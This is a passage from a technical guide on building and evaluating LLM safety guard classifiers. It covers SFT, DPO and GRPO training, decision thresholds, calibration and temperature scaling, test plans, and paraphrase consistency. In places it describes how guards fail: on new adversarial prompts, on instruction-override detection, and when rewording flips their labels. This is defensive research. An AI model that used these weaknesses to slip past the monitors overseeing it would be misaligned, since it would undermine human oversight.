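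F1 rose by an average of 45.1 points on the three new kinds of input and fell by 0.35 points on the eight familiar tests. Much of the gain came from ordinary classification training on the rewritten cases, which raised the average on the new inputs by 32 points even without the additional losses.

The small loss on familiar tests is encouraging, but the training data made forgetting less likely because it included ordinary prompts and replies, many from the same datasets as the tests. F1 also fell by just 0.7 on OpenAI Moderation, which supplied no training cases. Training without any safety examples is riskier. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) treats even benign fine-tuning as a vulnerability of guard models, and examines it by training WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A developer adapting a classifier should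 therefore keep some of the old kinds of input in the training data and rerun the old tests afterwards.

The gains on new inputs are harder to interpret because the starting scores depend on how researchers present the rules to the classifier. Pham and colleagues measured an F1 of 70.4 on DynaBench for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while Feng and colleagues measured 3.7 for the same model. The two teams' scores for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard were much closer, at 75.5 and 72.0, so the Qwen3Guard gap probably comes from how each team presented the rules to that model. Better instructions might have produced some of the gains without any training.

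Feng and colleagues also started from Qwen3Guard, then ran SFT on 10,939 examples, followed by their variant of GRPO. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% accuracy on their own test, compared with 59.0% for the original Qwen3Guard. On DynaBench, their model scored 71.8%, while DynaGuard, which started from a general model of the same size, scored 74.2%. DynaGuard had the advantage of training on DynaBench's training data. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues report applying the same training to a general Qwen3 model, so it is unclear how much starting from a classifier helped.

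An existing classifier may also keep using its old output format, as the AIMS SFT model did. Feng and colleagues taught the new format with SFT before reinforcement learning, and Pham and colleagues avoided the problem by using a classification head. Going straight from an existing classifier to GRPO with a new format is probably the riskiest order.

### How small the model can be

No published test shows the size below which GRPO stops helping a safety classifier. Finding it would require training models of several sizes with the same data and reward, and comparing each with an SFT-only model of the same size. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) comes closest, with guard models of 3 and 7 billion parameters for text, images, video and audio. At both sizes, the final GRPO model detected harmful prompts and replies better than the SFT model it started from.

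Developers have also used GRPO or close variants on smaller models. *MobileGrail* includes a guard with 1.6 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues trained one with 0.6 billion. Feng and colleagues report mixed changes across model sizes from SFT to reinforcement learning, but do not present these results as a controlled comparison. Of the GuardReasoner models, only the smallest got worse at classifying prompts after DPO.

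Size seems to matter more for complicated rules than for standard safety labels. The three DynaGuard models, which all had SFT and GRPO, show this:

| Parameters | Mean F1, six safety benchmarks | F1, DynaBench | Most rules before accuracy falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79.5 | 65.2 | 35 |
| 4 billion | 79.0 | 72.0 | 91 |
| 8 billion | 81.1 | 73.1 | 91 |

With a classification head, larger models may lose even their advantage on supplied rules. When Pham and colleagues repeated their training with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, average F1 on the three new kinds of input was only half a point higher than with the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

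GRPO may help very small models less because they don't use their own rationales well. If the label is equally likely to be right after a good rationale and a bad one, rewarding correct labels cannot teach the model to write better rationales. A developer can test this by inserting rationales that argue for the wrong label and measuring how often the classifier follows them. If it rarely does, GRPO is unlikely to help much, and plain SFT is the safer choice.

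### Matching the starting point to the training stages

Some of the conditions below rest on a single experiment, so they are reasons to try a combination first rather than firm rules.

| Starting point | First stage | Second stage | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | SFT with a classification head | None | The safety rules are fixed, labels are plentiful and speed matters most |
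| Instruction-tuned model | SFT on labels, or on intents and labels | None | The output must be short, or the model has about 1 billion parameters or fewer |
| Instruction-tuned model | SFT on intents or rationales | DPO on the SFT model's errors | The SFT model still makes enough mistakes to build pairs, and GRPO costs too much |
| Instruction-tuned model | GRPO | None | There are few labels, and the model already follows the required format when prompted |
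| Instruction-tuned model | SFT that includes the GRPO format | GRPO | There are many labelled examples, or prompting alone does not produce the format |
| Task checkpoint trained without rationales | Short SFT in the new format | GRPO | The developer wants to add rationales to a classifier that already works |
| Existing safety classifier | SFT on old and new kinds of input | None, or GRPO in the same format | Its definition of harm is close to the one needed, but it has to handle new kinds of input |

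## Setting the decision threshold and checking the confidence scores

A trained classifier can give every prompt a score as well as a label, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be before the application acts on it. Most published F1 scores are calculated at a threshold of 0.5, which is rarely the best choice for real traffic.

### Reading a score from the label

As with Shieldstral's "yes" and "no", a generative classifier's score is a probability of harm calculated from the logits of its two labels:

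s = σ(z_harmful − z_safe).

The difference z_harmful − z_safe is the log-odds of harm. It is 0 at a score of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Some labels take several tokens, and "harmful" and "harmless" may begin with the same one, so the developer should read the score at the first token where the labels differ.

If the classifier writes an intent or a rationale first, the score is the probability of harm given that text. Another sample might contain a different interpretation of the prompt and lead to a very different score. Averaging over several samples would capture some of this uncertainty, but it multiplies the compute needed for each check.

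### Choosing a threshold for a target false positive rate

Suppose an application can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. The developer can find the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect safe prompts from the application's own traffic, leaving out any used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. Here there are 2,000.
2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the 21st highest score and flag only prompts that score above it, so that at most 20 of the 2,000 are false alarms.
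4. Measure recall at this threshold on a separate set of harmful prompts.

If the measured false positive rate is 1% on 2,000 safe prompts, the actual rate is probably between 0.65% and 1.5%. With 200 prompts, it could be from 0.3% to 3.6%. XSTest is a poor source for these prompts because it has only 250 safe ones, all written to sound dangerous.

Tied scores can also limit the choice of threshold. If the software rounds the scores of 100 safe prompts to 1.000, no threshold can flag some of them and not others. Storing the log-odds instead of the rounded probability usually solves this.

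### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful prompts are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The table assumes 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful, and a classifier that catches 80% of the harmful ones.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
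| 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |

At a 5% false positive rate, there are about six false alarms for every true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate has to fall to about 0.8%. The table keeps recall at 80% to isolate the effect of the false positive rate, but a stricter threshold would also lower recall.

Because harmful prompts are rare, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags is close to its false positive rate. A developer can therefore notice many problems by tracking this share, without labelling anything. If it rises from 2% to 5% overnight, the most likely cause is an increase in false positives, unless the application is under attack.

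A developer who knows how bad each kind of error is relative to the other can calculate a threshold directly. If missing a harmful prompt is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag every prompt with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the application's own traffic. Suppose half the prompts in a test set are harmful, and 90% of those that score 0.9 are harmful. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, and the harmful and safe prompts are otherwise like those in the test set, only about 8% of the prompts that score 0.9 will be harmful.

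### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the label it chose, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". The calculation sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

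Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. An invented set of 1,000 predictions gives:

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% | 0.2 points |
| 200 | 80% | 75% | 1.0 points |
| 700 | 98% | 90% | 5.6 points |

The ECE is 6.8 percentage points, most of it from overconfidence in the last bin. Researchers use bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, and the choice can change the result.

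A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that labels everything "safe" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches none of the harmful traffic.

### What each objective does with a disputed label

The training objective affects what a score means. The following calculation is not from a published source. Suppose 80% of annotators label the crime novelist's request for a fake bank message harmful and 20% label it safe, and the training data contain both labels in those proportions. The classifier outputs only a label, and p is the probability it assigns to "harmful".

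When 80% of annotators choose a label, the average SFT loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. This loss is lowest at p = 0.80, so the score matches the share of annotators who chose the label.

In DPO, "harmful" is the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs. The average loss in its two-label form is then −0.8 log σ(βd) − 0.2 log σ(−βd), where d is the change in the log-odds of "harmful" from the reference policy. The loss is lowest when σ(βd) = 0.8, so d = log(4) / β, which is 4.62 when β is 0.3.

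In this example, 80% of the labels for an input agree, and the model outputs that majority label with probability p. If GRPO gives a reward of 1 for a matching label, the average reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. This is highest at p = 1, so GRPO still trains the model to always output the majority label, though disagreement slows the training.

| Objective | Log-odds of "harmful" | Score |
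|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| DPO, β = 0.3, reference at 0.50 | 4.62 | 0.990 |
| DPO, β = 0.3, reference at 0.80 | 6.01 | 0.998 |
| GRPO, no KL term | Keeps growing | Approaches 1 |

The third row describes DPO that starts from a well-calibrated SFT model and trains on the same disagreement again. Adding a KL term to GRPO makes little difference at the weight of 0.001 used for AIMS. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean reward, the best log-odds would still be 600 above the reference.

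A short training run may stop well before these end points. SFT reaches 0.80 only if the training labels preserve the disagreement. If the developer keeps just the majority label and trains for many passes, SFT can push the score towards 1 as well.

### SFT and GRPO compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the difference between SFT and GRPO that this calculation predicts. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 texts from the OpenAI Moderation set, then tested them on the rest of the set and on XSTest. Their GRPO runs had no KL term. The last column is for a modified version of GRPO. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

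| Test and model size | SFT | GRPO | Calibration-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, 1.7 billion | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.6 / 8.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation, 4 billion | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation, 8 billion | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
| XSTest, 1.7 billion | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 | 80.0 / 15.5 |
| XSTest, 4 billion | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 87.6 / 8.9 |
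| XSTest, 8 billion | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

In the GRPO column, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 100 in every row. That happens when a classifier is nearly 100% confident in every answer, so its ECE nearly equals its error rate. The confidence scores are then almost useless for deciding which answers the application should send for review.

GRPO improves accuracy less in larger models, but it does not harm calibration any less. The smallest model gained about four points of accuracy on each test. The largest gained 0.7 points on one test and lost 0.6 on the other, differences that could easily be due to chance. Its ECE at least roughly doubled.

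The SFT models wrote only a label, while the GRPO models wrote a rationale first, so the comparison changes the output format as well as the training objective. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test data to pick the best checkpoints, so all the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

Their further experiments suggest that the rationale strongly affects both the label and its probability. They sampled 64 outputs per prompt from the untrained models. On OpenAI Moderation, the models gave the chosen label a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.8% of outputs, whether or not it was right. When they replaced each rationale with one written for a different text and supporting the opposite label, the label changed in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

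Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the label token only extracts the verdict from the rationale. Its probability shows how clearly the rationale supports a label, not how likely the label is to be correct. GRPO cannot fix this by choosing among rollouts, because almost none express doubt. In the swap test, even the 1.7-billion-parameter model followed every swapped rationale, so GRPO can improve a small model's labels by improving its rationales.

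Their remedy applies the GRPO advantage to the rationale but not to the label token, which gets its own cross-entropy loss. If the sampled label is correct, its target probability is 1. If it is wrong, the target is 0.5 for each label, because a target below 0.5 for the sampled label would train the model to contradict its own rationale.

With two labels, this loss should lead to calibrated scores. In the disputed example, suppose the rationale is fixed and the model samples "harmful" with probability p. The average target for "harmful" is then p/2 + 0.4, which equals p only when p = 0.80. The average slope of the loss is half that of SFT on the same token. Yaldiz and colleagues gave this loss a weight of only 0.001, which may be why ECE fell in every row but stayed above the SFT value in five of the six.

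### Rationales at strict thresholds

Ferrao and colleagues ranked their classifiers by F1, and the GRPO model that wrote rationales came first. That ranking might not hold for an application that needs a very low false positive rate. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner's training data, which includes rationales. They tested it on nine sets of prompts and replies, either letting it write a rationale before giving the label or reading the label's score immediately.

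With a rationale, accuracy at the default threshold rose from 76.9% to 80.6%. But the default threshold flagged 15.3% of safe items, and at stricter thresholds the classifier did worse with a rationale than without one. The last two columns apply the measured recall to traffic in which 1% of items are harmful.

| False positive rate | Recall, no rationale | Recall, rationale | True alarms, no rationale | True alarms, rationale |
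|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 29% | 12% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 16% | 10% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 11% | 9% |

Recall would probably be lower in a real application for both formats, because these figures are based on the right threshold for each test set. In practice, developers have to choose the threshold beforehand.

The rationale pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of misclassified items. For one safe message from ToxicChat, an untuned Llama model gave a 9% probability of harm before the rationale and 99% after it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 safe prompts and most of the harmful ones score around 0.999. To cut false alarms to 100, the developer has to set the threshold inside that narrow band. Small differences between scores mean little there, and many harmful prompts fall below the threshold.

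Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores of many false alarms and found that the average rose steadily as the rationale got longer. Some of this rise was inevitable because they selected items that the model finally labelled harmful, but that does not explain why the scores finished so close to 1. In one test of an untuned Llama model, however, rationales corrected 705 of 1,095 false alarms and introduced 63 new ones. Rationales can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to filter out.

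The fine-tuned model produced extreme scores after SFT alone, so GRPO is not necessary to cause them. SFT on rationales teaches the model that the label is almost certain once the rationale is complete. Untuned models showed the same pattern, so it is probably not fully explained by rationale training making the model's direct answers unusually cautious. For example, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 31.7% to 8.1% when it wrote a rationale.

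Asking the model to state its confidence as a number did not help in a separate test with QwQ-32B. With a rationale, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% using the stated confidence and 16.8% using the label token. Without a rationale, it was 10.0% and 30.6%. Stated confidences take only a few values, so many prompts get the same score. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better, raising recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with a rationale, but answering directly, without a rationale, still did better overall.

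The most promising remedy is to average the scores from the two formats. With an untuned Qwen2.5-14B on the safety data, this kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from rationales and had the highest recall at a strict threshold:

| Output | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 79.4% | 32.6% |
| Rationale, then label | 81.9% | 30.4% |
| Average of both scores | 81.8% | 33.9% |

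The average does not always perform best. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for direct answers. Chegini and colleagues tried averaging only on untuned models, so a developer should test it before relying on it for a fine-tuned guard. Averaging also requires a rationale for every prompt, which makes it unsuitable where speed matters most.

### Calibration in released guards

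Guard models were already overconfident before GRPO was used to train them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Every guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10 points on both prompts and replies. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4, but its ECE ranged from 4.4 on one benchmark to 33.8 on OpenAI Moderation. Several guards, including WildGuard, were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions.

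*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well each label predicts the text instead of predicting the label from the text. It hides about 15% of the tokens in a prompt and estimates their probability twice, once assuming the prompt is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-probabilities serves as the log-odds of harm. All the hidden tokens contribute, so a single alarming word should have less influence.

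The table shows averages over seven test sets. Log loss is the mean cross-entropy of the scores, which penalises confident errors heavily.

| Guard | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 13.8 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard's ECE is only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, but its log loss is much lower. ECE alone is not enough to judge confidence scores. For example, Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its log loss is more than three times as high and is worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every prompt a score of 0.5. Lek and colleagues also measured how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard's rate was low, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher.

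The gain in calibration came without a loss in classification. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 on the six sets that contain both classes was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. But with its standard settings, LLaDA-Guard scores three random selections of hidden tokens under each of the two labels, so each check takes six evaluations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Lek and colleagues did not train an ordinary guard on the same data for the calibration comparison, so some of the calibration gain may come from the starting model or the data.

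Studies can report very different ECE values for the same model and dataset. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation, Lek and colleagues report 28.8, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5. Lek and colleagues counted the model's "controversial" label as harmful, which gave an F1 of 66.1. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 78.8, so they probably counted the label as safe. If so, much of the higher ECE reflects a disagreement about what counts as harmful, which shows up in the calculation as overconfidence. A developer should therefore measure calibration on labels that follow the application's own safety rules.

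### Temperature scaling and what it cannot repair

The simplest repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T:

s_T = σ((z_harmful − z_safe) / T).

At a temperature T of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled validation data, without retraining the classifier.

Dividing the log-odds by T does not change the order of the scores, so recall at a 1% false positive rate stays the same once the developer adjusts the threshold to the new scores. Labels at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because log-odds above zero remain above zero. Temperature scaling can make a score of 0.99 more accurate as a probability, but it cannot correct ranking errors, such as a novelist's harmless prompt scoring higher than a real fraudster's.

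Temperature scaling can correct the DPO scores in the disputed-label calculation. With a reference model that gives both labels equal probability, DPO multiplies the correct log-odds by 1/β, so a temperature of 1/β, here 3.3, brings the score back from 0.990 to 0.80. After long GRPO training, prompts with 20% disagreement and prompts with none may both score almost exactly 1, in which case no temperature can separate them.

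A temperature fitted on one dataset may also fail to improve calibration on others. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. The first Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 on XSTest, but its average over all the prompt benchmarks fell only from 28.5 to 26.3. Llama Guard 3's average stayed at 16.1.

More flexible methods can shift the scores as well as compress them. Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset to the log-odds, and isotonic regression fits a rising step-shaped curve. For the smallest GRPO model in the Yaldiz experiments, isotonic regression lowered ECE on OpenAI Moderation from 12.2 to 4.8, close to the SFT model's 3.5. However, if nearly all scores are close to 1, the fitted curve can lower ECE by replacing them all with the average accuracy, and the scores would still not show which answers are more likely to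 be wrong.

Another option is to train for calibration from the start. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on several versions of each case, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They added a loss that compares the classifier's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If the classifier is 95% confident on an agent's log but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the loss penalises the gap. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because an application can send uncertain cases to a person.

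The table gives ECE for this loss and for alternatives on the same 0.6-billion-parameter guard. Contextual calibration corrects for the label the model favours when the input has no content, and Thermometer trains a small extra model to choose the temperature.

| Method | Agent logs | Agent logs with rules | Conversations with rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
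| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Calibration loss in training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

The new loss changed F1 by at most about two points on any of the three tests. Thermometer came fairly close without changing the classifier, so it may be the better choice for a guard that is already in use.

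Pham and colleagues also tested how many cases the guard could decide by itself if it passed the uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. With the calibration loss, it decided 73% to 78% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% without it. The guard without the loss had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, so adding the loss partly trades accuracy for coverage. A developer should compare the two guards at the same error rate before deciding how many reviewers the application needs.

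## Testing the finished classifier and tracing its failures

After setting the threshold, the developer should test the classifier on text that was not used to build it. An average F1 score combines errors with different causes, so the developer should test for each kind of error separately.

### A test plan

| Test data | What to report |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the application's own traffic | False positive rate and the share of prompts flagged |
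| Adversarial prompts from a source not used in training | Recall for each kind of disguise |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | False positive rate |
| Several wordings of the same text | How often the label changes, in each direction |
| The same text under different safety rules | How often the label changes when it should, and when it should not |

The test data should not come from any source that the developer used for training, choosing checkpoints or setting the threshold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% accurate on 145 newly written ones. Some of the public prompts may have been in Qwen3Guard's training data, but the new prompts were also harder, so the gap can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

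A very low score can also mean that the test does not suit the classifier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes two classifiers that scored poorly at detecting attempts to override an assistant's instructions. One was trained to detect such attempts and had an F1 of 0.721 on familiar data but 0.004 on data from another source, so little of what it had learned carried over. The other, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, scored zero because its 14 categories of harm don't include such attempts. More data might help the trained detector, but Llama Guard 3 needs different safety rules.

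Every report should include the false positive rate alongside F1. *Exstill* (2026) compares a guard called Polyglot-DC2-Guard with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Their F1 scores are within about one point, but Polyglot-DC2-Guard flags 9.8% of harmless prompts and Qwen3Guard flags more than twice as many. These measurements come from Polyglot-DC2-Guard's developers. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.26% and a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest. That is 10 of the 250 safe prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts could be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

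Developers also need to repeat the training. F1 varied by about 0.01 between DPO runs on AIMS. With that much variation, it takes about nine runs of each method to establish a difference of 0.01 in F1, and about four to establish one of 0.02.

A useful way to compare two finished classifiers is to look only at the prompts where one is right and the other is wrong. If the first classifier is right on 40 of 60 such prompts, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This method is more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals, but it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result.

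### The AIMS classifiers side by side

Ferrao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with every method on the same annotations, but the methods differed in other ways too.

| Method | Mean F1 | Tokens written | Help from other models | How the result was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on intents and labels | 0.792 | 18 | None | Best of 6 learning rates |
| LE-DPO | 0.812 | 26 | None | Best of 10 runs, after a search over 6 settings |
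| Distillation | 0.820 | 144 | Rationales from a teacher | Probably best of 48 runs |
| GRPO, full reward | 0.836 | 194 | A judge throughout training | One reported run |

Ranking the models by F1 gives the same order as ranking them by output length. Distillation and GRPO are the most comparable, because both models write reasoning before the label, and their scores differ by 0.016. Without the judge, GRPO scored 0.818, about the same as distillation. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the intent reward than for GRPO itself.

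The GRPO instructions also included advice that a prompt about a sensitive topic is usually safe, while one that enables harm is not. A model needs this advice for XSTest, but the SFT and DPO instructions left it out. Ferrao and colleagues report no score for the untrained model with the GRPO instructions, so some of GRPO's advantage might come from the instructions rather than the training.

GRPO also used far more computation, and it may have updated more of the model's weights. The other methods trained small adapters with QLoRA, but the published GRPO settings list no adapter.

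The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ferrao and colleagues chose checkpoints on data from ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, and the AIMS prompts come from the same collection as WildGuardTest. Only XSTest and OpenAI Moderation have no such connection. Averaging the published scores by group gives:

| Method | ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardTest | XSTest and OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best prompt | 0.658 | 0.762 | 0.833 |
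| SFT | 0.734 | 0.856 | 0.818 |
| LE-DPO | 0.779 | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| GRPO, format and label reward | 0.759 | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| GRPO, full reward | 0.776 | 0.863 | 0.884 |

On the two unconnected benchmarks, SFT and LE-DPO both did slightly worse than the untrained model. All of their improvement came from benchmarks that share a source with the training or validation data. GRPO with the full reward outscored SFT by similar amounts in the first and last columns (0.042 and 0.066), and it was the only method to score much higher than the untrained model on unconnected data. Two benchmarks are a small sample, and XSTest is the one best suited to the GRPO instructions. These results are still better evidence for GRPO than the overall mean, where LE-DPO is much closer to GRPO.

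### Which errors the AIMS classifiers make

The SFT model made 61 errors on AIMS validation data and 205 on WildGuardTest. About two-thirds of these errors were cases of missed harm. Its 252 errors on ToxicChat were split almost evenly between missed harm and false alarms. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model misses hidden harm in adversarial prompts and flags too many ordinary ones.

Shares of errors depend heavily on the mix of the test set, though. The error counts and F1 scores together imply these rates for the SFT model:

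| | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are missed harm | 69% | 48% |
| Share of harmful prompts missed | 19% | 33% |
| Share of safe prompts flagged | 7% | 3% |

The model missed a larger share of the harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on WildGuardTest, and wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe ones. False alarms make up half of its ToxicChat errors mainly because about 93% of the prompts there are safe. A developer who saw only that half the errors were false alarms might raise the threshold for ordinary traffic, and the model would then miss more than the third of harmful prompts it already misses.

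For 66% of the SFT model's errors on AIMS, 69% on WildGuardTest and 73% on ToxicChat, at least one of the LE-DPO, IF-DPO and GRPO models classified the prompt correctly. All three models got the remaining prompts wrong, roughly 30% of the SFT errors. Counting a correction by any of the three models raises these percentages. If each model independently corrected 30% of the errors, at least one would be right on 66% of them. A second SFT run with a different random seed would also correct some errors, but Ferrao and colleagues don't report how many.

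The counts for each dataset only partly fit the pattern that DPO corrects cover stories and GRPO corrects false alarms:

| | AIMS | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by GRPO and neither DPO model | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| Corrected by both DPO models and not GRPO | 5 | 19 | 27 |

On ToxicChat, DPO corrected more errors that GRPO missed than the other way round, which would be unexpected if DPO helped only with cover stories. The two methods probably only tend to correct different kinds of error, and nobody has published these counts separately for missed harm and false alarms. GRPO did correct 71 of the SFT model's roughly 131 false alarms on ToxicChat.

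Six of those 71 are especially useful for diagnosis because the two models wrote nearly the same intent but gave opposite labels. In the earlier example about illegal activities, the SFT model wrote "Ask about instructions for illegal activities" and flagged the prompt. The GRPO model wrote "on" instead of "for" and labelled the prompt safe. Ferrao and colleagues count two intents as nearly identical if the words they share make up more than half of all the different words in the two. These two share five of their seven different words.

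They infer that GRPO ties the label more closely to the intent. But the GRPO model writes about 170 tokens of reasoning first, and the label may depend on that reasoning instead. A developer could test this by pasting the GRPO model's intent into the SFT model's output and generating the label again. If the label stays "harmful", it depends on the wording of the prompt. Deleting the reasoning from the GRPO model's output and regenerating the label would show how much that label depends on the reasoning.

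Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. ToxicChat's annotators marked a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" as safe, but all four models flagged it. In another prompt, someone claiming to be a civil engineer asked how to remove a large old structure in a simulated world. The prompt is labelled "harmful", but every model described it as a request for a demolition guide and labelled it safe, and Ferrao and colleagues admit that this reading is not obviously wrong. Before training on such prompts again, a developer should have two people relabel them without seeing the old label or the model's answer.

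### Rewording the text

A classifier that responds to meaning should give the same label to two sentences that say the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on replies. One safety classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 41%.

Qwen 1.5, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. It then paraphrased each answer and removed the paraphrases that it classified as having a different meaning. The label flip rate is the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that the safety classifier labels differently. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the rate was 50% for answers that it scored as clearly unsafe, 83% for uncertain ones and 0.25% for clearly safe ones.

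To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them without any human labels:

1. The guard scores every paraphrase of an answer.
2. A formula turns those scores into one target for the whole set.
3. Training reduces the average distance between each score and the target.

Using the mean or median score as the target made the guards less accurate, probably because it pushed most scores towards "safe". The paper's own formula sets the target at a percentile of the safety scores that depends on whether they have a long tail on one side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and otherwise the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

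The table shows average flip rates and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human labels, all in percent.

| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
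| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

Flip rates fell for every guard, and accuracy rose for all but one. The smallest ShieldGemma ended up the most consistent guard but got about half of the answers wrong, so a low flip rate doesn't mean a guard is accurate.

The flip rates overstate how often labels change in practice. Each rate gives equal weight to the clearly unsafe, uncertain and clearly safe answers, although the clearly safe group is probably by far the largest and has almost no flips. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were similar enough by human ratings. One accepted paraphrase replaced "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard could reasonably score the two differently. A stricter cut-off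 raised the filter's precision to 92% but accepted only 7% of the true paraphrases.

Training also carried over imperfectly to styles the guards had not seen, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flip rates fell for clearly unsafe answers in all six guards, but rose for clearly safe answers in three of them, from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian.

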